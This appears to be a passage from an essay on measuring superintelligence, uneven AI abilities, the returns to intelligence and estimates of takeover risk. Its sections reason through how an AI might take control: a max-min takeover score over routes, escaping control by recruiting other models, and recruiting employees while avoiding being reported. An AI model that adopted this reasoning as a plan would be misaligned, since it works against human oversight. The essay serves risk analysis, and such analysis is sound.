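OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also measures progress by task length. OpenAI expects that systems will soon be able to do tasks that take a person days or weeks, but says "we do not know how to think about" systems that could do tasks that would take a person centuries. No one person has done such a task, so nobody could time one. An evaluator would have to estimate how long a team would need, and a team of 100 people working for two years isn't the same as one person working for 200.

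OpenAI also estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen about 40-fold a year. This estimate doesn't need a unit of intelligence, because it only requires identifying systems that perform equally well and comparing their costs. It measures how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper, but not how far the best systems have advanced.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale in 2007 that doesn't involve humans at all. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

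Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could produce and that gives the agent rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a K of 10 has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one with a K of 20 about 1 in a million.

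The scale has a true zero, for an agent that never gets any reward, and a maximum that some ideal agent would reach. If we could calculate Υ, we could compare a mouse, a person and a superintelligence without asking how rare any of them is. But no algorithm can calculate K in general, so nobody knows the score of any person or AI system. Legg and Joel Veness built an approximate test in 2011 that uses random short programs as environments. It can rank simple learning algorithms, but these environments have little in common with running a laboratory or winning an election.

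Υ would be hard to interpret even if we could calculate it. An agent whose score rose from 0.70 to 0.71 might have learned a trivial game that a short program can describe, or it might have mastered an enormous number of complicated environments.

Legg and Hutter's formula uses simplicity as the weight, but this does not resolve Chilson and Schwitzgebel's arbitrary-weighting argument, because simplicity is measured by program length, which depends on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can put almost any agent near the top or bottom of the scale. In a language with a one-bit command for "play chess against a strong opponent", half of the total weight would go to chess, and a chess program could outrank every person alive.

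## Superhuman in one domain and superhuman in all

A chess program can beat everyone alive and be useless at everything else, so hardly anyone would call it a superintelligence. Definitions of superintelligence require a system to be superhuman across many domains. But they differ over which domains count, which humans the system has to beat, and by how much. So a system could meet one definition years before it met another.

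### What the definitions require

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". He doesn't specify which humans he means, though his 1998 definition required the intellect to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Neither definition quantifies the margin.

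*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system's performance by the share of skilled adults it beats: at least 50% for "Competent", 90% for "Expert", 99% for "Exceptional" and all of them for "Superhuman". The comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing would be compared with that of fluent English speakers. The paper calls a system an artificial superintelligence (ASI) if it is superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

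A system that was very slightly better than the best human at everything would reach the top level in *Levels of AGI*. The paper leaves open how many tasks a system must pass, but describes the likely share as very high and probably below 100%, since people are also better at some tasks than others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several grades of generality. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that *Levels of AGI* allows a system to be only "narrow" or "general".

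Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a much higher bar. Their AGI is about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks, but their ASI must outperform large groups of experts at virtually all of them. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. If there were 20,000 experts, it would have to outdo 200,000 years of expert work in one year. (With the technology of 2010, the experts couldn't win by building an ASI first and asking it for the answer.)

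The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until development has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the tens of thousands of signatories. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and anyone drafting a law based on the statement would have to choose between the two.

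Two other definitions allow no exceptions. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) requires an AI to be significantly more intelligent than humans "in all respects", and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) requires it to outperform collective human expertise across all domains.

| Definition | Domains | Humans it must beat | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | virtually all domains of interest | not specified | "greatly exceeds" |
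| *Levels of AGI* | a very high share of non-physical tasks | every skilled adult, individually | none |
| *From AGI to ASI* | virtually all domains of human activity | tens of thousands of experts together | better work in a tenth of the time |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | essentially all cognitive tasks | all humans, individually or together | "significantly" |

Which humans a system is compared with probably makes the biggest difference. A system slightly better than any living mathematician would be superhuman at mathematics according to *Levels of AGI*. But it might prove far fewer theorems in a year than the whole profession does in ten, which would leave it well short of what Genewein and colleagues require. Theirs is the only definition in the table that puts a number on the margin, though the AI Futures Project also does so, using standard deviations.

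None of these definitions marks the point at which takeover becomes possible. Phrases such as "virtually all" allow exceptions, which could include abilities that a takeover needs. Suppose a system is superhuman at 95% of tasks and a takeover plan requires 20 of them. If those 20 were chosen at random, the chance that the system was superhuman at every one would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But the system could also have become dangerous long before it reached 95%, if it was good at the tasks a takeover requires.

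### One system, three verdicts

The table below scores a hypothetical system on a scale where the median adult gets 50, a typical expert 80 and the best human 100. The example rests on the generous assumption that points keep the same meaning above 100. The last column shows how much each domain might matter for takeover, though other people would choose different weights.

| Domain | Score | Takeover weight |
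|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 170 | 5% |
| Recalling facts | 160 | 5% |
| Programming and hacking | 150 | 25% |
| Persuasion | 85 | 20% |
| Strategy | 75 | 20% |
| Running a project for months | 30 | 25% |

The average score is 112, above the best human's. The minimum is 30, below the median adult's. The takeover-weighted sum is 93.5, between an expert's score and the best human's.

If we cap every score at 100, as Hendrycks and colleagues in effect do in their definition of AGI, the average falls to 82 and the weighted sum to 74.5. The system now looks like an expert at best, although its abilities haven't changed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that any weighting is arbitrary applies to a profile this uneven.

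*Levels of AGI* would also leave the system's rating unclear, because the rating depends on the share of domains in which a system must beat the median. This system does so in five of the six domains, or 83%. It would be at least Competent if the rule required 80%, but if the rule required 90%, its one weak domain would keep it at the lowest level, "Emerging".

Some researchers prefer to judge a system by its weakest area. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), an AI system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score in each family is its worst result there. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, on ten mental faculties such as memory, learning and social understanding. They would expect a system below the median in even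 one faculty to struggle with some real-world tasks. Their most demanding example is a system at the 99th percentile in all ten. They don't use the best person in the sample as the standard because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate, a problem that would also affect any test for "better than all humans".

Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that people who judge AI by its best performances tend to be optimistic about its capabilities, while those who judge it by its worst tend to be pessimistic. Two people could therefore agree on every score in the table and still disagree about how advanced the system is.

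For takeover, a weighted sum is the wrong calculation even if the weights are right. Brilliant hacking can't make up for failure at a different step that the plan also needs. It would be better to list possible routes to takeover, find the system's lowest score among the abilities each route requires, and take the highest of those results:

takeover score = max over routes (min over abilities the route needs)

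Suppose one route to takeover needs hacking, persuasion and months of project management, and the system's weakest ability among these scores 30. Another route would take only a few days, so it needs only hacking and strategy, and the system's weaker ability of the two scores 75. The system's takeover score is then 75, and its inability to run a long project doesn't matter.

If a human accomplice or another AI system could run the project, the first route would no longer depend on that 30 and its score would rise to 85. So evaluators also need to know which of a system's weaknesses others could compensate for. The method's main limitation is that evaluators might not think of every route.

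### What chess and Go engines carried over

The clearest cases of superhuman ability in one domain are game programs, and their skill did not transfer. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) calls AlphaGo superhuman at Go and "not competent at anything else". AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one general method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go.

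Chess skill doesn't transfer very well in people either. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess lessons for children and found little or no benefit to other abilities in studies where the comparison group did a different activity. Strong chess players tend to score somewhat above average on intelligence tests, but probably because people who learn quickly also get better at chess.

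A system that is superhuman in one domain can also have large weaknesses within that domain. In a study first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. Their program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a chain of stones that closes into a ring, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used the same trick to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

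Elo ratings cannot represent these results, because KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Winning 97% of games implies a rating about 600 points above the opponent's, which would put the attacker far above the best humans. Yet ordinary amateurs can beat it, because it plays Go badly in every other respect. So "superhuman at Go" describes how KataGo does against opponents who play normally.

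Researchers then tried to repair the weakness. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested three defences and trained new attackers against each:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers add positions with the trick to its training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

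Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same trick. The defenders knew exactly what the weakness was and could generate as many practice games as their resources allowed, but they still couldn't remove it.

The attacks on KataGo do not show that people could beat a hostile AI system in the same way. The attackers learned by playing KataGo a huge number of times. People might be able to practise against a copy of a hostile system if its developer still had one, but they might get only one chance against the system itself. They would also have to know which of its abilities to attack.

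### Uneven results in current models

Language models are far more general than Go programs, but their abilities are also uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that perform at expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Researchers call such a profile jagged, and Schneider's savant systems are an extreme case of it.

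It can be hard to tell in advance which tasks an AI model will do well. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which management consultants used AI on realistic tasks. They did much better with it on some tasks, but on a problem that looked similar, those who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. The experiment used GPT-4, which is now very old, but a user who knows only a model's average accuracy still can't tell whether it will do well on a particular task.

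The best recent results are in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts from October. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic also each released a preprint meant to refute the exponential time hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Genewein and colleagues call these "candidate" refutations, so it would be premature to treat them as established. A proof of another conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, followed in November. Even with the refutations unconfirmed, this work is at or beyond the level of leading mathematicians.

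Skill at mathematics didn't guarantee success at simple games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July 2026, although the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the same model with solving an old conjecture in graph theory.

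OpenAI traced much of this failure to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The official harness didn't keep the model's earlier reasoning. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and let the model compress long histories, the score roughly tripled. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

The harness also explains the two very different scores that GPT-6 Astra got in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation that runs the benchmark, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. The effect depended on how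 much reasoning the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact, Astra did very well even at the lowest setting. It could clearly learn the games, so its main difficulty with the Standard harness was probably keeping track of what it had worked out. The Provider Adapter supplies memory, not solutions, so the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in suggesting that the harness deserves the credit.

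The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, so 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models. The 99.9% score seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players didn't forget their reasoning after each move. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and success at them does not show that a system could manage a company or win a war.

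Other leading models have since caught up on this benchmark, but not all models have. ARC Prize's leaderboard for late November 2026 includes these results:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
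| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the first two benchmarks, which consist of static puzzles, but are 70 points apart on the third, which consists of games. Different harnesses may explain part of this gap. GPT-6 scores 99.95% on the same leaderboard, so at least some of the high scores probably come from the more generous harness. Even so, a forecaster who knew only the first two scores would have expected the two models to do about equally well at the games.

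Published scores for the strongest models increasingly show strengths and few weaknesses. But Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues point out large gaps in the benchmarks for attention, learning, social understanding and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Most of the remaining weaknesses may therefore be in areas that few people test.

### Whether strength in one domain can repair the others

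The risk from a system depends more on how long its weaknesses will last than on its current mix of strengths and weaknesses. If a system that excels at programming and AI research can use those skills to fix its other weaknesses, a low score in persuasion or planning protects people only until it does so.

A model can sometimes make up for a weakness by writing software. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could run its own code. For each game, Astra built tools, including programs that read the board, searched for moves and checked its predictions. In a maze game, it wrote a program for navigation, then one for combat and one to predict where the patrols would go. This is direct evidence that programming skill can help a model with unfamiliar problems, at least when they have fixed rules that a program can represent.

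A system can also use other models to make up for its weaknesses. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) proposes combining models with different strengths so that they compensate for each other's weaknesses. A system trying to escape human control might find this harder, since it would need the other models to cooperate or at least not report it.

The most powerful method is to train a better successor. The researcher, whether a person or an AI system, has to notice the weakness, find a way to measure it, create suitable practice and get enough computing power. Current models may often fail to notice the weakness. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that they lack the metacognition that lets people notice mistakes and compensate for them, as when a student works harder after a bad mark. But developers can notice weaknesses themselves, and they have good commercial reasons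 to ask the model to help fix them.

Practice is a more lasting obstacle, because feedback comes much more slowly for some abilities than for others. Suppose an AI system needs 10,000 attempts to learn a skill and can make 1,000 at a time. Learning would take ten hours if each attempt were a one-hour programming task, but five years if each were a real six-month negotiation. A good simulation would shorten this greatly, but someone would first have to know enough about negotiation to build one.

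The Go defences show that even fast feedback may not be enough to fix a weakness. Researchers had a precise description of KataGo's weakness, and computers can play practice games quickly, but all three defences failed against new attackers. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol's poor scores at unfamiliar games improved greatly when OpenAI changed two settings. It seems that GPT-5.6 Sol already had much of the ability it needed but was held back by its harness, whereas KataGo had learned a wrong way of judging positions. It isn't possible to tell from a low score alone which kind of problem a system has.

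Automated AI research could also speed up progress on all abilities even if the general factor is contingent. An AI system that did most of the separate work on each ability would make that work cheaper, so the abilities could all improve faster than they do now. They would still improve at different rates, because the system would make quicker progress on abilities where it could test its own results.

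An AI system's abilities could develop in a dangerous order. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues warn about a system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning. It is quickly clear whether code works or a hacking attempt has succeeded, but it may take years to find out whether a decision was wise. An AI system that improved itself might therefore become better at hacking long before it became better at judging when to use that skill.

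Developers could directly test how far a model can use its strength in one domain to improve in others. They could give a model that is excellent at AI research a fixed amount of computing power and ask it to improve a copy of itself in several weak domains, some with fast feedback and some with slow. A human team would attempt the same task with the same computing power. The evaluators would need to keep the final tests secret from both the model and the team.

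## How much power additional intelligence gives

An AI system with no weak domains would still have to turn its abilities into influence over people and physical things. Nobody has observed a superintelligence doing this, but psychologists have spent about a century measuring how much people's ability affects how well they do, mostly at work.

### Test scores and job performance

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) combined 85 years of research on how well employers can predict a new employee's performance. For jobs of medium complexity, general mental ability correlated at 0.51 with performance, which researchers mostly measured by supervisors' ratings. The correlation was 0.23 for completely unskilled jobs and 0.58 for professional and managerial ones.

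Employers tend to turn away weaker applicants, which narrows the range of scores and lowers the correlation, so researchers have scaled these figures up to correct for it. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier researchers scaled them up too far. Earlier researchers took the size of the correction from studies of applicants, but about 80% of the studies they corrected tested people who already had the job and had mostly been hired on grounds other than their scores.

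Their own estimate is 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) reports an even lower figure, 0.22, from 153 samples collected this century. The dispute continues because some psychologists object that leaving out a correction is also a subjective decision.

We can turn each correlation into a prediction for someone who scores 1 SD above the mean:

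extra output = correlation × SDs above the mean × SD of output

Schmidt and Hunter put the SD of output in skilled work at 32% of the average worker's output, which gives these results:

| Source | Correlation | Expected percentile for performance | Extra output at +1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 69th | 16% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 62nd | 10% |
| *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* | 0.22 | 59th | 7% |

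Someone who outscores 84% of people on the test should produce about 10% more than average. That difference would matter to an employer with thousands of staff, but it would not raise concern that the person might take over the company.

### From one standard deviation to nine

The superintelligent researcher in the AI Futures Model is slightly more than 9 SDs above the median researcher. To extend the calculation that far, we have to decide whether each SD adds the same amount of output or multiplies output by the same factor. The table shows output as a multiple of the average under both assumptions, with a row for the research taste in that model:

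| Assumption | +1 SD | +3 SD | +9 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled work, each SD adds 10% | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.9 |
| Skilled work, each SD multiplies by 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 2.4 |
| Professional work, each SD adds 28% | 1.28 | 1.84 | 3.5 |
| Professional work, each SD multiplies by 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.10 | 9.2 |
| Research taste, each SD multiplies by 1.53 | 1.53 | 3.58 | 46 |

(The 28% comes from Schmidt and Hunter's correlation of 0.58 for professional jobs and an SD of output of 48%.)

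Few samples of employees include anyone much above +3 SD. At +3 SD, the two assumptions' estimates for skilled work differ by only 0.03, far too little to detect in supervisors' ratings. At +9 SD, one assumption's estimate for professional work is more than twice the other's, and we can't determine which is closer from any data on people.

Even the right curve for people might not apply to a machine. The correlation comes from people who do the same job with similar tools and the same number of hours in the day. A slightly cleverer clerk processes more forms. A much more capable system might write software that makes the forms unnecessary, or it might still have to wait for the same signatures as everyone else. A correlation of 0.31 means that ability accounts for only about 10% of the variance in performance (0.31²). The rest comes from things like effort, health, experience and luck, and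 we don't know what would take their place in an AI system.

### Ability, careers and wealth

Careers are a somewhat more direct measure of power than job ratings. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) follows 1,650 people who were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at "name brand" or Fortune 500 companies. These rates are far above those of the general population, but more than 90% of the group had neither position.

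Even among people who score in the top 1% on aptitude tests, higher scorers tend to earn more doctorates and patents. The review *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* concludes that there seems to be no threshold beyond which more aptitude stops mattering.

A Swedish study, *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), seems to contradict this. It compared the earnings of 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. A University of Amsterdam news release (2023) suggests that luck and social background probably explain much of this pattern.

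Finnish data show no such plateau. Terviö's preliminary draft *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) used similar military tests and found that average ability rose fastest near the top of the earnings distribution. He couldn't explain the difference from Sweden. But even in Finland, the average test score of the top 1% of earners was only at the 80th percentile, so in both countries the top earners are mostly not the most able people.

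This doesn't mean that ability stops helping. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 are exceptionally able, and 5% of them become rich, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. Exceptional ability then makes a person ten times as likely to become rich. But the rich will consist of 5 exceptionally able people and about 50 others, because the others are far more numerous. Terviö also compared average earnings at different levels of ability, and found that they rose with ability all the way up.

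These studies suggest that greater ability improves the odds of winning a contest over control, but that some combination of luck, inherited position and the number of competitors usually outweighs it. However, the studies cover only a narrow range of ability and people who compete under shared laws.

### Chess with pieces missing

Chess lets us measure how large a disadvantage greater skill can overcome, because a strong player can start without some of their pieces. Players count a pawn as 1 point, a knight as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a full army is worth 39 points, not counting the king. Several grandmasters have played programs at such odds:

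| Year | Program | Opponent and approximate rating | What the program gave up | Score, program first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Rybka | Jaan Ehlvest, 2,600 | a pawn | 5½–2½ |
| 2016 | Komodo | Hikaru Nakamura, 2,790 | a pawn or a similar advantage | 2½–1½ |
| 2020 | Komodo | David Smerdon, 2,500 | a knight | 1–5 |

Komodo's rating in 2020 was roughly 900 points above Smerdon's, so with equal armies Smerdon would have expected to score about one point in 180 games. A one-knight advantage, less than 8% of the army by points, was enough for him to win easily, though six games are a small sample.

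Programs have since got better at this kind of game. An ordinary chess program picks its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so when it is a piece down it does little to set problems that a person might get wrong. The developers of Leela Chess Zero trained versions specifically for games at odds, one of which can start without its queen and still beat many experienced amateurs in fast games. Predicting an opponent's mistakes seems to be a somewhat different skill from finding the best move.

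Some chess positions are lost no matter how skilled the player is. A player with only a king will lose to anyone who has a king and queen and knows the standard method, which a child can learn in an afternoon. An AI system that began with very few resources could be in a similar position, if people knew what to do and did it.

The result also depends on how much the game rewards skill. A superintelligence could do no better than draw at noughts and crosses against someone who knows the game. Chess rewards skill far more, but it also suits computers because both players see the whole board and a program can work out exactly what position any move will produce.

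Poker players can't see their opponents' cards. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at a six-player version of poker by about 5 big blinds (a standard bet) per 100 hands. Luck typically moves a player's result by around 100 big blinds over the same number of hands. A player with this advantage has the following chances of being ahead:

| Hands played | Average lead, in big blinds | SD from luck | Chance of being ahead |
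|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | over 99.9% |

Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who put warfare in the same category as poker. In both, good moves reliably improve the odds, but the outcome stays uncertain. An AI system that risked everything on one attempt at takeover would depend on luck much more than one that could make thousands of small gains without anyone noticing.

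### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei suggests thinking about such limits the way economists think about labor and machines. They ask how much more a farm or factory would produce with one more worker or machine if everything else stayed the same. Amodei asks the same about intelligence and calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence. A project can have more intelligence than it can use, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots.

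Some problems take time to solve. Cells take time to divide, and a trial of a drug's effects over five years takes five years. Other problems require more data. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, but they can't choose between them without results from accelerators that cost billions.

Some systems are also very hard to predict. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measurements that are twice as accurate then extend the useful forecast by two days, and measurements about a thousand times as accurate (ten doublings) extend it by only 20 days. More intelligence might improve the forecasting method, but it couldn't supply measurements that nobody had taken.

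Politics may be similar. Sotala describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task itself was impossible.

Sotala replies that the existence of a limit on prediction doesn't show that humans are close to it. This reply is stronger in some fields than others. Intelligence analysts often never learn whether they were right, so they have little chance to improve, and an AI system that collected better feedback might predict much more accurately. If small accidents decide the outcome, as they may in politics over decades, better feedback won't help.

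Physical resources can matter more than skill. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of battles in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. In this model, a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, so a force with a tenth as many units as its enemy needs units 100 times as effective to match it. The model leaves out surprise, deception and winning over allies, where greater intelligence would probably help most.

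The last limit is other people, who can refuse permission, pass laws or fight back. Unlike the weather, they can also change their behaviour once they understand what an opponent is doing.

Amodei gives examples of how intelligence might get around such limits. Researchers who are short of results from human trials could design better experiments on cells, or help reform how trials work. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies that each work faster than a person, and guesses that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is about ten times the normal speed, so even on an optimistic view, a huge increase in the supply of intelligence leads to a much smaller increase in results.

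Amodei was writing about medicine, where a researcher who skips a safety trial has failed at part of the job. A system seeking control could ignore any rule it could get away with breaking, so laws and procedures would limit it less than they limit medical research. However, it would be more constrained by people trying to stop it.

### Writing code and releasing software

Programmers have adopted AI earlier and more widely than most people, so their work offers a good test of how much these limits matter. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. For developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone, output rose by these amounts:

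| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage, from 180% for commits to 30% for releases. Four large app marketplaces show the same pattern, as new apps became more common overall from mid-2025, but total use of them in the first three months after release didn't increase.

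Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort, such as checking the code. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At 0, AI's output couldn't replace human effort at all, and at 1 or above, enough AI could raise output without limit.

A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong the bottleneck is. If A is AI's contribution and H is human effort, both starting at 1, then output is

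Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A doubles, output rises by 21%, and even if A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. But if AI also learns to do the checking, so that A and H both double, output doubles. Amodei and people who expect a slower effect disagree mainly about how soon AI will be able to increase H.

There are signs that it has begun to. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and interactive agents raised them by another 20%. These results are consistent with autocomplete helping only with writing code and agents also helping at later stages. *AI as Normal Technology* would lead us to expect the remaining delay, since people still have to review the software and decide to use it.

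The study is a weaker guide to contests for control, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for people to approve or adopt its code. But if an AI system attacked a company, no human would check its work for mistakes beforehand. A large increase in lines of code also isn't a measure of intelligence, since agents can write long programs where short ones would do.

### Persuading people

An AI system could also try to overcome people's resistance by talking to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders in almost 19,000 online conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person.

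| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without these limits | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them, but no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

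AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write and how fast. Its average message was 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its speed and message length. With those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. There was little sign in these conversations that AI had found arguments no person could think of.

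The study is evidence against the general idea behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, but it doesn't quite test the prediction itself. The debaters couldn't paste in prepared text, and nobody had to do much against their own interests. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, but making a small donation is very different from helping an AI system escape.

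Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate follow-up, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

This would be a serious problem for an AI system that needed lasting public support, unless it could keep talking to people. It would matter much less if the system only needed someone to do one irreversible thing, such as handing over a password. The system would also have to reach that person, and people may be more careful with a stranger at work than in a paid survey.

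Failed attempts carry a risk too. Suppose an AI system tries to recruit employees one at a time, and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. If nobody reported it, the system would almost certainly recruit someone within 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ is over 99%). But if 10% of attempts led to a report, and the first report ended the attempts, its chance of recruiting anyone first would be 0.5/(0.5 + 10), or about 5%. Tripling its success rate would raise this chance to 13%. Reducing the reporting rate from 10% to 1% would instead raise it to 33%, even if the system became no more persuasive.

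## How the analogy enters estimates of takeover risk

Published estimates of the chance that AI systems take control from people range from well under 1% to near certainty. Forecasters disagree about what goals the systems will have, and they also imagine very different systems. Some imagine a system with one general level of ability far above ours, others imagine one with a list of separate skills, and many never say which they mean.

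### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the risk into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy. (He has since moved to Anthropic to work on its model Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.) Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and all of them are for 2070:

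| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build the relevant AI systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against our wishes are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
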